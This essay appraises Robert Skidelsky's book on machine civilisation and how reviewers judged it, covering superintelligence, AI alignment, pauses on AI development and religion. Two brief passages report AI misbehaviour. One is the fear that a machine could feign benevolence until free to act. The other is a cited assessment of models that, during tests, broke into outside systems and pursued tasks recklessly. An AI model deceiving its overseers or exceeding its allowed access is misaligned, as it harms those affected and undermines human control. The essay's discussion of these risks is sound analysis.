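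The step from utility to intelligence is the weakest in the argument, and Bostrom does not make it. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". A utilitarian would think such a place worthless, however clever its machines, because no one would be there to enjoy it. Skidelsky also quotes, without naming its author, the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man need ever make. He leaves out Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Much of Bostrom's book is about how hard that condition would be to meet.

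Ord and MacAskill also differ from the "untrammelled" utilitarians described in the lecture. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord appeals partly to what we owe past generations, who handed down a civilisation that we could lose. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill says that concern for the future does not justify violating people's rights. Skidelsky can still reply that people are tempted to override "the common decencies of life" when the numbers are large enough, whatever their official theory allows.

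He has a stronger case when he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of an action over such long periods. Longtermists answer that extinction is an exception, since its effects would certainly last. That is a good reason to prevent extinction, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular plan for the next million years.

Some of the lecture's claims were wrong or out of date. Skidelsky described Bostrom as head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed seven months earlier, in April 2024. He also called MacAskill the head of the Global Priorities Institute, whose founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

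### Moral rules for a machine

According to Skidelsky, the transhumanists expect superintelligence to bring either immortality or total disaster. They think a machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was free to act, so they want to give it moral rules before it takes control. But the only rules available are human ones, which are imperfect and conflict with one another, so Skidelsky sees "no possibility" of binding a superintelligence to an agreed morality. He also asks why such a machine should be an effective altruist.

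Skidelsky moves between the problem of choosing rules for a machine and the separate problem of making the machine follow them. Engineers might fail at the second even if everyone agreed on morality. Moral disagreement is also not the main obstacle to preventing the disaster he fears most, because people who disagree about abortion or taxes can still agree that a machine should not exterminate them.

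Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, had already addressed the choice of rules in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and do not have to discover the true morality. Designers might start from values that many traditions share, such as human rights, ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combine people's opinions by something like a vote.

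Democracies already handle moral disagreement in roughly this way, so "no possibility" is too strong. But people can also disagree about which procedures are fair, and a government that hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals may not want a fair one. The preface to *The Machine Age* names the conflict between democracies and despotisms as an obstacle to agreed rules, and Gabriel's proposal does not remove it.

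### Machines that do not understand

Skidelsky also denies that machines understand anything. In chapter 15 he argues that AI succeeds at syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, but falters at semantics, their meaning. CEME's reviewer quotes his example of the tree outside his window. He sees the tree, is aware that he is seeing it, and has beliefs and feelings about it. He thinks a purely material account of the world has trouble explaining how his thoughts can be about the tree. In the Brompton lecture he concludes that machines are "information processors, not knowledge producers", and that we have already lost the argument for human uniqueness when we call them intelligent.

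He may be right about experience, but a machine can do a great deal without it. The same lecture gives the example of a worker who makes an acceptable pair of shoes by following step-by-step instructions in augmented-reality goggles. Skidelsky says it would be odd to claim that this worker knows how to make shoes, but the worker has still made them. Similarly, a program can break into a hospital's computers without understanding what a hospital is.

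Nautilus' *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad Bad Idea* separates consciousness from intelligence, two ideas that Skidelsky tends to join. Consciousness is about how things feel, whereas definitions of intelligence emphasise the ability to achieve goals flexibly in varied environments. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, is sceptical about conscious machines but calls today's systems "arguably already intelligent". At Bard, Skidelsky said that we should worry about the AIs we have or know how to make, not conscious ones.

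The distinction may also explain a sentence that The Spectator quotes against him, "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being." The reviewer takes this to mean that superintelligence is impossible, and objects that true AI does not exist yet, so the only science of it is what its builders are still working out. If Skidelsky meant superintelligence, the objection is right. But the paperback's glossary says that superintelligence, if anyone achieves it, "carries obvious risks" of enslaving or destroying people, which suggests he thought it possible. He may have meant a conscious machine or a godlike one, though science has not ruled out a conscious machine either.

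Erik Larson, a critic of AI hype, wrote in his review of *Mindless* that there is no evidence of machines "coming alive" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society*, 2025). But AI models can break into real outside systems without being alive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes models that did so during tests, where they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

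### Whether anyone will stop

Skidelsky's most serious charge against the transhumanists is that they see the danger and carry on. He thinks they are too entranced by their dream "to propose shutting AI down before it reaches super-intelligence". As evidence he quotes Ord's statement that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe, because it would stop humanity from ever fulfilling its potential. But Ord is writing about a permanent freeze on technology in general, so someone could agree with him and still want to ban superintelligence for fifty years.

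The charge was already too sweeping when the book came out in November 2023. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a transhumanist who had worked on the risks of superintelligence for two decades, had argued in *Time* that pausing AI development was not enough and that the world should shut it down entirely.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Many signatories have no connection with transhumanism, so the statement is poor evidence of what Ord or Bostrom would accept.

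People who are trying to build such machines have also proposed limits. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that AI companies might agree to cap how fast their systems' abilities grow each year, and that an international authority should inspect the most advanced projects. They thought trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

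Skidelsky had already objected to proposals of this kind. At Bard he said that pauses like the six-month one Elon Musk called for in 2023 were only meant to give people time to develop safety mechanisms, while "the God Project itself remains on track". This objection applies better to the OpenAI proposal, which would slow the work without ending it, than to the 2025 statement, whose ban has no end date. It is also awkward coming from him. In the Brompton lecture he says that the most the transhumanists offer is a "pause for reflection", but he ends his own Big Issue article by asking for "a long pause for reflection".

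Skidelsky goes further in the later *Humans and Machines*, where he suggests that a pause might ideally end in a global agreement to ban, or at least slow down, the most dangerous research. He fears that military competition will prevent this, because a government that expects its enemies to use AI will not want to fall behind. He argues that treaties on poison gas and nuclear weapons had some success because those weapons were specific and inspectors could identify them, whereas AI is spreading into almost every military activity, from drones to intelligence and command.

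This is a better explanation for the failure to stop than the transhumanists' dream, since a general can want a more capable AI without caring about immortality or the far future. But Skidelsky may be too pessimistic about inspection. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than the software in a drone.

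## How the book ends and how reviewers judged it

Skidelsky doubts that governments will stop the most dangerous research, and he has little more hope that people will change course on their own. In his preface, he asks what advice to leave to the next generations and finds "basically two alternatives": they can look for technical solutions to the dangers technology has created, or they can depend less on machines. He thinks technical solutions might "salvage fragments of human life" but would destroy everything that gives life value. Only depending less on machines makes sense to him. But that would require a way of thinking in which religion and science both guide people's lives, and he finds it "inconceivable" that enough people will recover one in time.

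This choice rules out three of the five futures in his introduction, because they depend on more technology: the liberation that Keynes expected, the rule of a benevolent superintelligence, and the contented servitude that Huxley feared. That leaves physical catastrophe and the future he associates with Dostoevsky, in which people might regain a lost world "through religion and simple things". These two are related because, as Skidelsky notes, the survivors in prophecies of catastrophe usually return to a simpler life. A disaster could therefore force people into the change that he doubts they will choose. This is probably what he means when he writes in the preface that "a plague of locusts is a necessary prelude to the Second Coming".

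### The optimal crisis

In the Finale he gives this idea a more secular form, the "optimal crisis", which he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. Such a crisis is deep enough to change how people think but not so deep that it wipes them out. Skidelsky's example is Europe, which in his view became peaceful only after two world wars had killed millions.

The example is less encouraging than he suggests. The first of those wars was a terrible crisis, and twenty years later Europe fought another. Skidelsky also limits his claim to civilisations that survived their ordeals, which leaves out the cases that would count against it. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a crisis will be the right size, and a nuclear war or an engineered virus might be too large the first time. He sensibly says that people can't arrange optimal disasters and shouldn't try, but this leaves his readers with little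 to do except wait. He closes the book with a line from the Little Apocalypse, the passage in Mark's gospel in which Jesus foretells wars but adds that "the end shall not be yet".

### Imperfection and culture

Skidelsky rejects technical solutions because, as he argues in the Finale, people create culture by turning their imperfections into aesthetic and moral values. Making people perfect would therefore end what makes them human, and he writes that "A culture of robots is a contradiction in terms." *A Tale of Frankenstein* (Skidelsky, 2024), another text of his Bard lecture, gives the argument a religious form. On this older view, evil is a challenge that God has set humanity, and a world without anything low or evil would lose its harmony.

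This argument has some merit. Nobody could write a tragedy about people who never died or made mistakes, and courage would mean little if nothing were dangerous. But this is a reason not to remove every imperfection, and curing malaria comes nowhere near doing that. If the argument applied to each imperfection separately, it would also count against using anaesthetics.

It also misses most of the technical solutions that people propose. A solar panel or a vaccine against an engineered virus doesn't change anyone's character. Skidelsky is more convincing about solutions that work by controlling people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone who tries to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. People might survive under such a system but lose much of what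 they wanted to survive for. Skidelsky needed to distinguish such surveillance from solar panels, but in the preface he condemns all technical solutions together.

### Why he turns to religion

In the Finale, Skidelsky says people cannot imagine a different way of living because they "can no longer imagine a God who cares for us". Steven Poole, reviewing the book in The Spectator on 18 November 2023, replied that plenty of people can still imagine a God who cares for them, and that the trouble is "He cares for no one else".

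Skidelsky quotes Einstein's remark that science without religion is lame and religion without science is blind, but it does not help his case much. Einstein, like Skidelsky, wanted science and religion to work together. But he did not mourn the God whose loss Skidelsky blames, and in the same 1940 paper he urged religious teachers to give up the idea of a personal God.

Religion also has an awkward place in the history the book tells. Luka Murphy, a graduate student who reviewed it in the *Catholic Herald* of September 2024, points out that Skidelsky adopts Weber's theory of how Calvinism helped capitalism grow. The Calvinists asked every Christian "to be a monk all his life" while removing the old prohibitions on acquiring wealth. If Weber was right, religious belief helped to start the machine age, and whether a revival would make people less dependent on machines would depend on the kind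 of religion revived. Poole describes Skidelsky's hopeful alternative as "a kind of sociable monasticism", which suggests small communities with modest wants that most people seem unlikely to join.

Skidelsky did not entirely give up. In an interview that *The Independent* of Uganda republished, he urged religious leaders to lead the debate about AI in language striking enough to command attention (Skidelsky, 2024). Some have since tried. When Pope Leo XIV explained his choice of name in May 2025, he compared AI to the industrial revolution that Leo XIII had faced. A pope can draw attention to the subject, but Skidelsky questioned whether enough people would change how they live, and how soon.

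### Whether there are only two choices

Skidelsky suggests a third option. He ended the Bard lecture by asking whether people could stop some lines of research by refusing to fund them, and whether every invention is bound to be used. He also wondered about allowing only research whose benefits are beyond dispute, as in medicine. He then objected that every benefit has a drawback, and that how people weigh the two depends "ultimately on a religious view of life's meaning and purpose".

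That last step is doubtful. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although their citizens had different religions or none. Chemists found substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. The agreement combined restraint with a technical solution, so Skidelsky's two alternatives do not exclude each other. His own definition of technology also leaves people free to take only what they want from it, as the union at the Boliden mine did when it set terms for the self-driving trucks.

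The ozone treaty was an easy case, however, because few companies made the chemicals and no government thought it would lose a war without them. Skidelsky is pessimistic about politics in general. Anjalika Bardalai quotes his view that history does not suggest "a democratic system can deal with the scale of the problems" facing the planet. In the Finale he also blames technology's critics, who never produced a political programme that worked. These are better reasons for gloom than the decline of religion, but they are reasons to work on the politics, and he says very little about how to do that.

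Skidelsky also leaves open whether there could be a technology with Chinese or Indian characteristics. In his web summary he asked only whether it was possible, but in Miami he asked whether it was even desirable. The *Library Journal* reviewer took him to be urging readers to learn from civilisations not driven by machines, but his brief sketch of those civilisations doesn't support such a definite reading.

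### A book about books

Reviewers complained most often that the book lacks focus. In *Human Says No*, his review for the November 2023 issue of the *Literary Review*, the historian David Edgerton called it a book about books and said that most of those books are not about machines. He thought Skidelsky plays down the machines in those that are, and concluded that the book is neither a history of machines nor a history of how people have thought about them. Andrei Rogobete, reviewing it for CEME, called it a history of ideas about machines. Rogobete's description is more accurate, as long as "machines" includes people and societies that someone has treated as machines.

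Mark O'Connell, in the *New Statesman* of 27 November 2023, could not find the idea that the subtitle promises. He noted that the book has a preface, an introduction and a prologue before the main text, as well as a glossary that defines the internet, but he still thought Skidelsky was unclear about the point he was setting out to make. He called the book "well-meaning and learned but unfocused". *Publishers Weekly* (2024) more bluntly called it "a ramble". Kirkus gave the book a star, its mark for books of exceptional merit, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the book as "rather scattershot" and "a mixed bag".

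The complaint about summaries is more specific and more damaging. O'Connell, Poole and Murphy all object to the pages Skidelsky spends on the plots of famous novels, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Murphy adds that Skidelsky covers the whole economic and political history of China and India in a single chapter. Bardalai, writing for the Society of Professional Economists on 21 March 2024, found that many sections read like literature reviews, and that Skidelsky repeats himself because he applies the mechanical philosophy first to work and then to society.

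Skidelsky anticipated this criticism in the preface, where he wrote, "The book is over-ambitious", and admitted that he had only scratched the surface of much of the specialist literature. He argued that the relationship between people and machines had become the most urgent problem of the time and called for thinking about the meaning of human life rather than for another specialist. This is a good defence of the book's range, but it does not excuse retelling Orwell, which takes up space he could have given to China or to an argument about what should be done.

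### Gloom and factual slips

Several reviewers found the book gloomy. The *New York Times Book Review* of 6 October 2024 called it a "brooding meditation". Rogobete, who refers to Skidelsky in the past tense and so probably wrote after his death in April 2026, thinks the book's assessment of technology is "unduly negative" and gives too little weight to new products and better working conditions. Skidelsky could have answered that such gains make life less inhumane without making it less inhuman, although workers who benefit from them, such as miners who no longer breathe dust, may not care about the distinction.

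The German publisher, dtv, made the book sound more cheerful. The German subtitle, which Skidelsky gives on his website, means roughly "from the delusion of progress to an economy of the just life". In its catalogue, dtv promises that the book will show readers what they must watch for if they want to keep the future in their own hands. Readers who bought it for that reason may not have expected the passage about locusts. Academic journals and the German press seem to have taken little notice of the book, though Martin Burckhardt and Hopkins Stanley interviewed Skidelsky about the German edition.

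Poole found most of the factual errors. Skidelsky writes that ancient Greece "produced philosophers, not scientists", and Poole answers that the Greeks proved the earth was round and measured the distance to the moon. Skidelsky would have done better to say that the Greeks seldom used their science to make things, which fits his introduction's distinction between knowledge and know-how. He also claims that technology since the eighteenth century "has lost all contact with imitating nature", but the word "all" makes this indefensible. Poole cites the Wright brothers, who spent hours watching turkey buzzards glide, and the neural networks behind modern AI, which are loosely modelled on connections in the brain.

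Poole's third objection is weaker. Skidelsky describes the outbreak of the First World War as an escape from the strains of industrial life, and Poole finds this curious because the war was the first large-scale mechanised one. But the young men who welcomed it in 1914 did not know what it would be like, and some of them wrote of it as a release, as Rupert Brooke did in his sonnet "Peace". A stronger objection is that the mood of volunteers does not explain why governments went to war.

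Other reviewers added smaller complaints. Murphy regrets the "well-worn tropes" about Catholic idolatry and the sale of indulgences, which are unhelpful in a book that hopes for a religious recovery. Kirkus points out that Mad Max, to whom Skidelsky compares Elon Musk, is the hero of his films. In the same review, Kirkus calls Icarus an inventor, although in the myth his father Daedalus invented the wings.

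### Too soft or too hard on capitalism

O'Connell and Rogobete make opposite political criticisms. O'Connell thinks Skidelsky is so cautious that he warns readers against "any kind of serious critique of capitalism". Rogobete, whose centre studies the ethics of enterprise and markets, sees Marx's ideas throughout the book, from the alienation of workers to the "dead capital" that rules them. He says the book shows no appreciation of the entrepreneurial spirit and underplays government-directed research, such as military work during the Cold War.

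That last charge is unfair, because Skidelsky says in his introduction that governments and entrepreneurs paid for most of the work on AI, and he also discusses military science. Otherwise, each critic is right about half of the book. Rogobete is right about how much Skidelsky blames capitalism, and O'Connell is right that he is unwilling to call for abolishing it.

In the Finale, Skidelsky answers both of them in advance by claiming that the real opposition is "between humans and humanity". He explains this obscure phrase in the Bard lecture. "Humans" are particular people, and "humanity" is an abstraction that planners invoke when they set out to improve those people. He quotes William Blake, who thought that anyone who wants to do good must do it in "Minute Particulars". Socialists can be as fond of the abstraction as capitalists, and O'Connell quotes a good example from the book, Lenin's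 admiration for Taylor's scientific management.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that public ownership alone would make factory work humane, but it does little to answer who gets the gains from automation, which depends on ownership, taxes and bargaining power. Skidelsky knows this from his own criticism of Keynes, and Bardalai quotes him asking whether a privately owned economy can share the gains widely enough or whether that requires socialism. In the Finale, he repeats that the gains do not spread automatically, then changes the subject to the mechanical philosophy.

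### The praise, and what the publisher made of it

Most reviewers, though they disagreed about much else, preferred the book's material on work and economics. Bardalai called the section on work the strongest and said that Skidelsky "demolishes" the reassurance about retraining. Poole thought him stronger on Ricardo, Smith, Marx and Keynes, and enjoyed his "bracing argument" against people who dismiss job losses. O'Connell liked the account of Taylor and the mechanisation of labour best, and Kirkus preferred the economics and history to the cultural criticism. Murphy, the exception, found the last section the most compelling, though he noted that it offers no cure.

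Some reviews were simply favourable. Harvey Freedenberg in *Shelf Awareness* (23 July 2024) called the book a "crisp survey" that should stimulate debate rather than stifle it. John Berthelsen in *Asia Sentinel* (21 September 2024) thought it "remarkably erudite".

Erik Larson gave the most interesting praise, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* on 2 August 2025. In the passages that Mind Matters quotes, he says that Skidelsky goes beyond Zuboff's complaint about data to a "more fundamental question", what it means for people to live inside a machine civilisation. Larson does not mind that Skidelsky offers no list of remedies. He thinks the problems come from the stories people have told about machines and themselves, and he values the book for turning readers away from the excitement of innovation and back to understanding. This description fits the historical chapters well but the preface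 less so, because there Skidelsky recommends a remedy and then despairs of it.

The American publisher, Other Press, made the reception look warmer than it was. It quotes Edgerton in the *Literary Review* on "a warning from history", followed by "That is certainly needed." Edgerton was saying that criticism of technology's boosters is needed, and his next sentence begins "Yet this is not a book about machines". The publisher also quotes "A grand history of 'the mechanical philosophy'" from *The Spectator*, where Poole had written that this was what the book "aims to be". It then uses an ellipsis to skip Poole's complaints about Greek science and the imitation of nature, and resumes at "an elegant story" about capitalism, which he did mean as praise.

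The quotation from *Publishers Weekly* omits the words "It's a ramble, but", and the one from Kirkus consists of the star and the review's opening question. The *New York Times Book Review* appears at the top of the page and reports Skidelsky's warning that the promise of a better world "is open only to a tiny minority". Kirkus quotes what looks like the same sentence from the book, in which Skidelsky says only that few people can escape "the burden of work".
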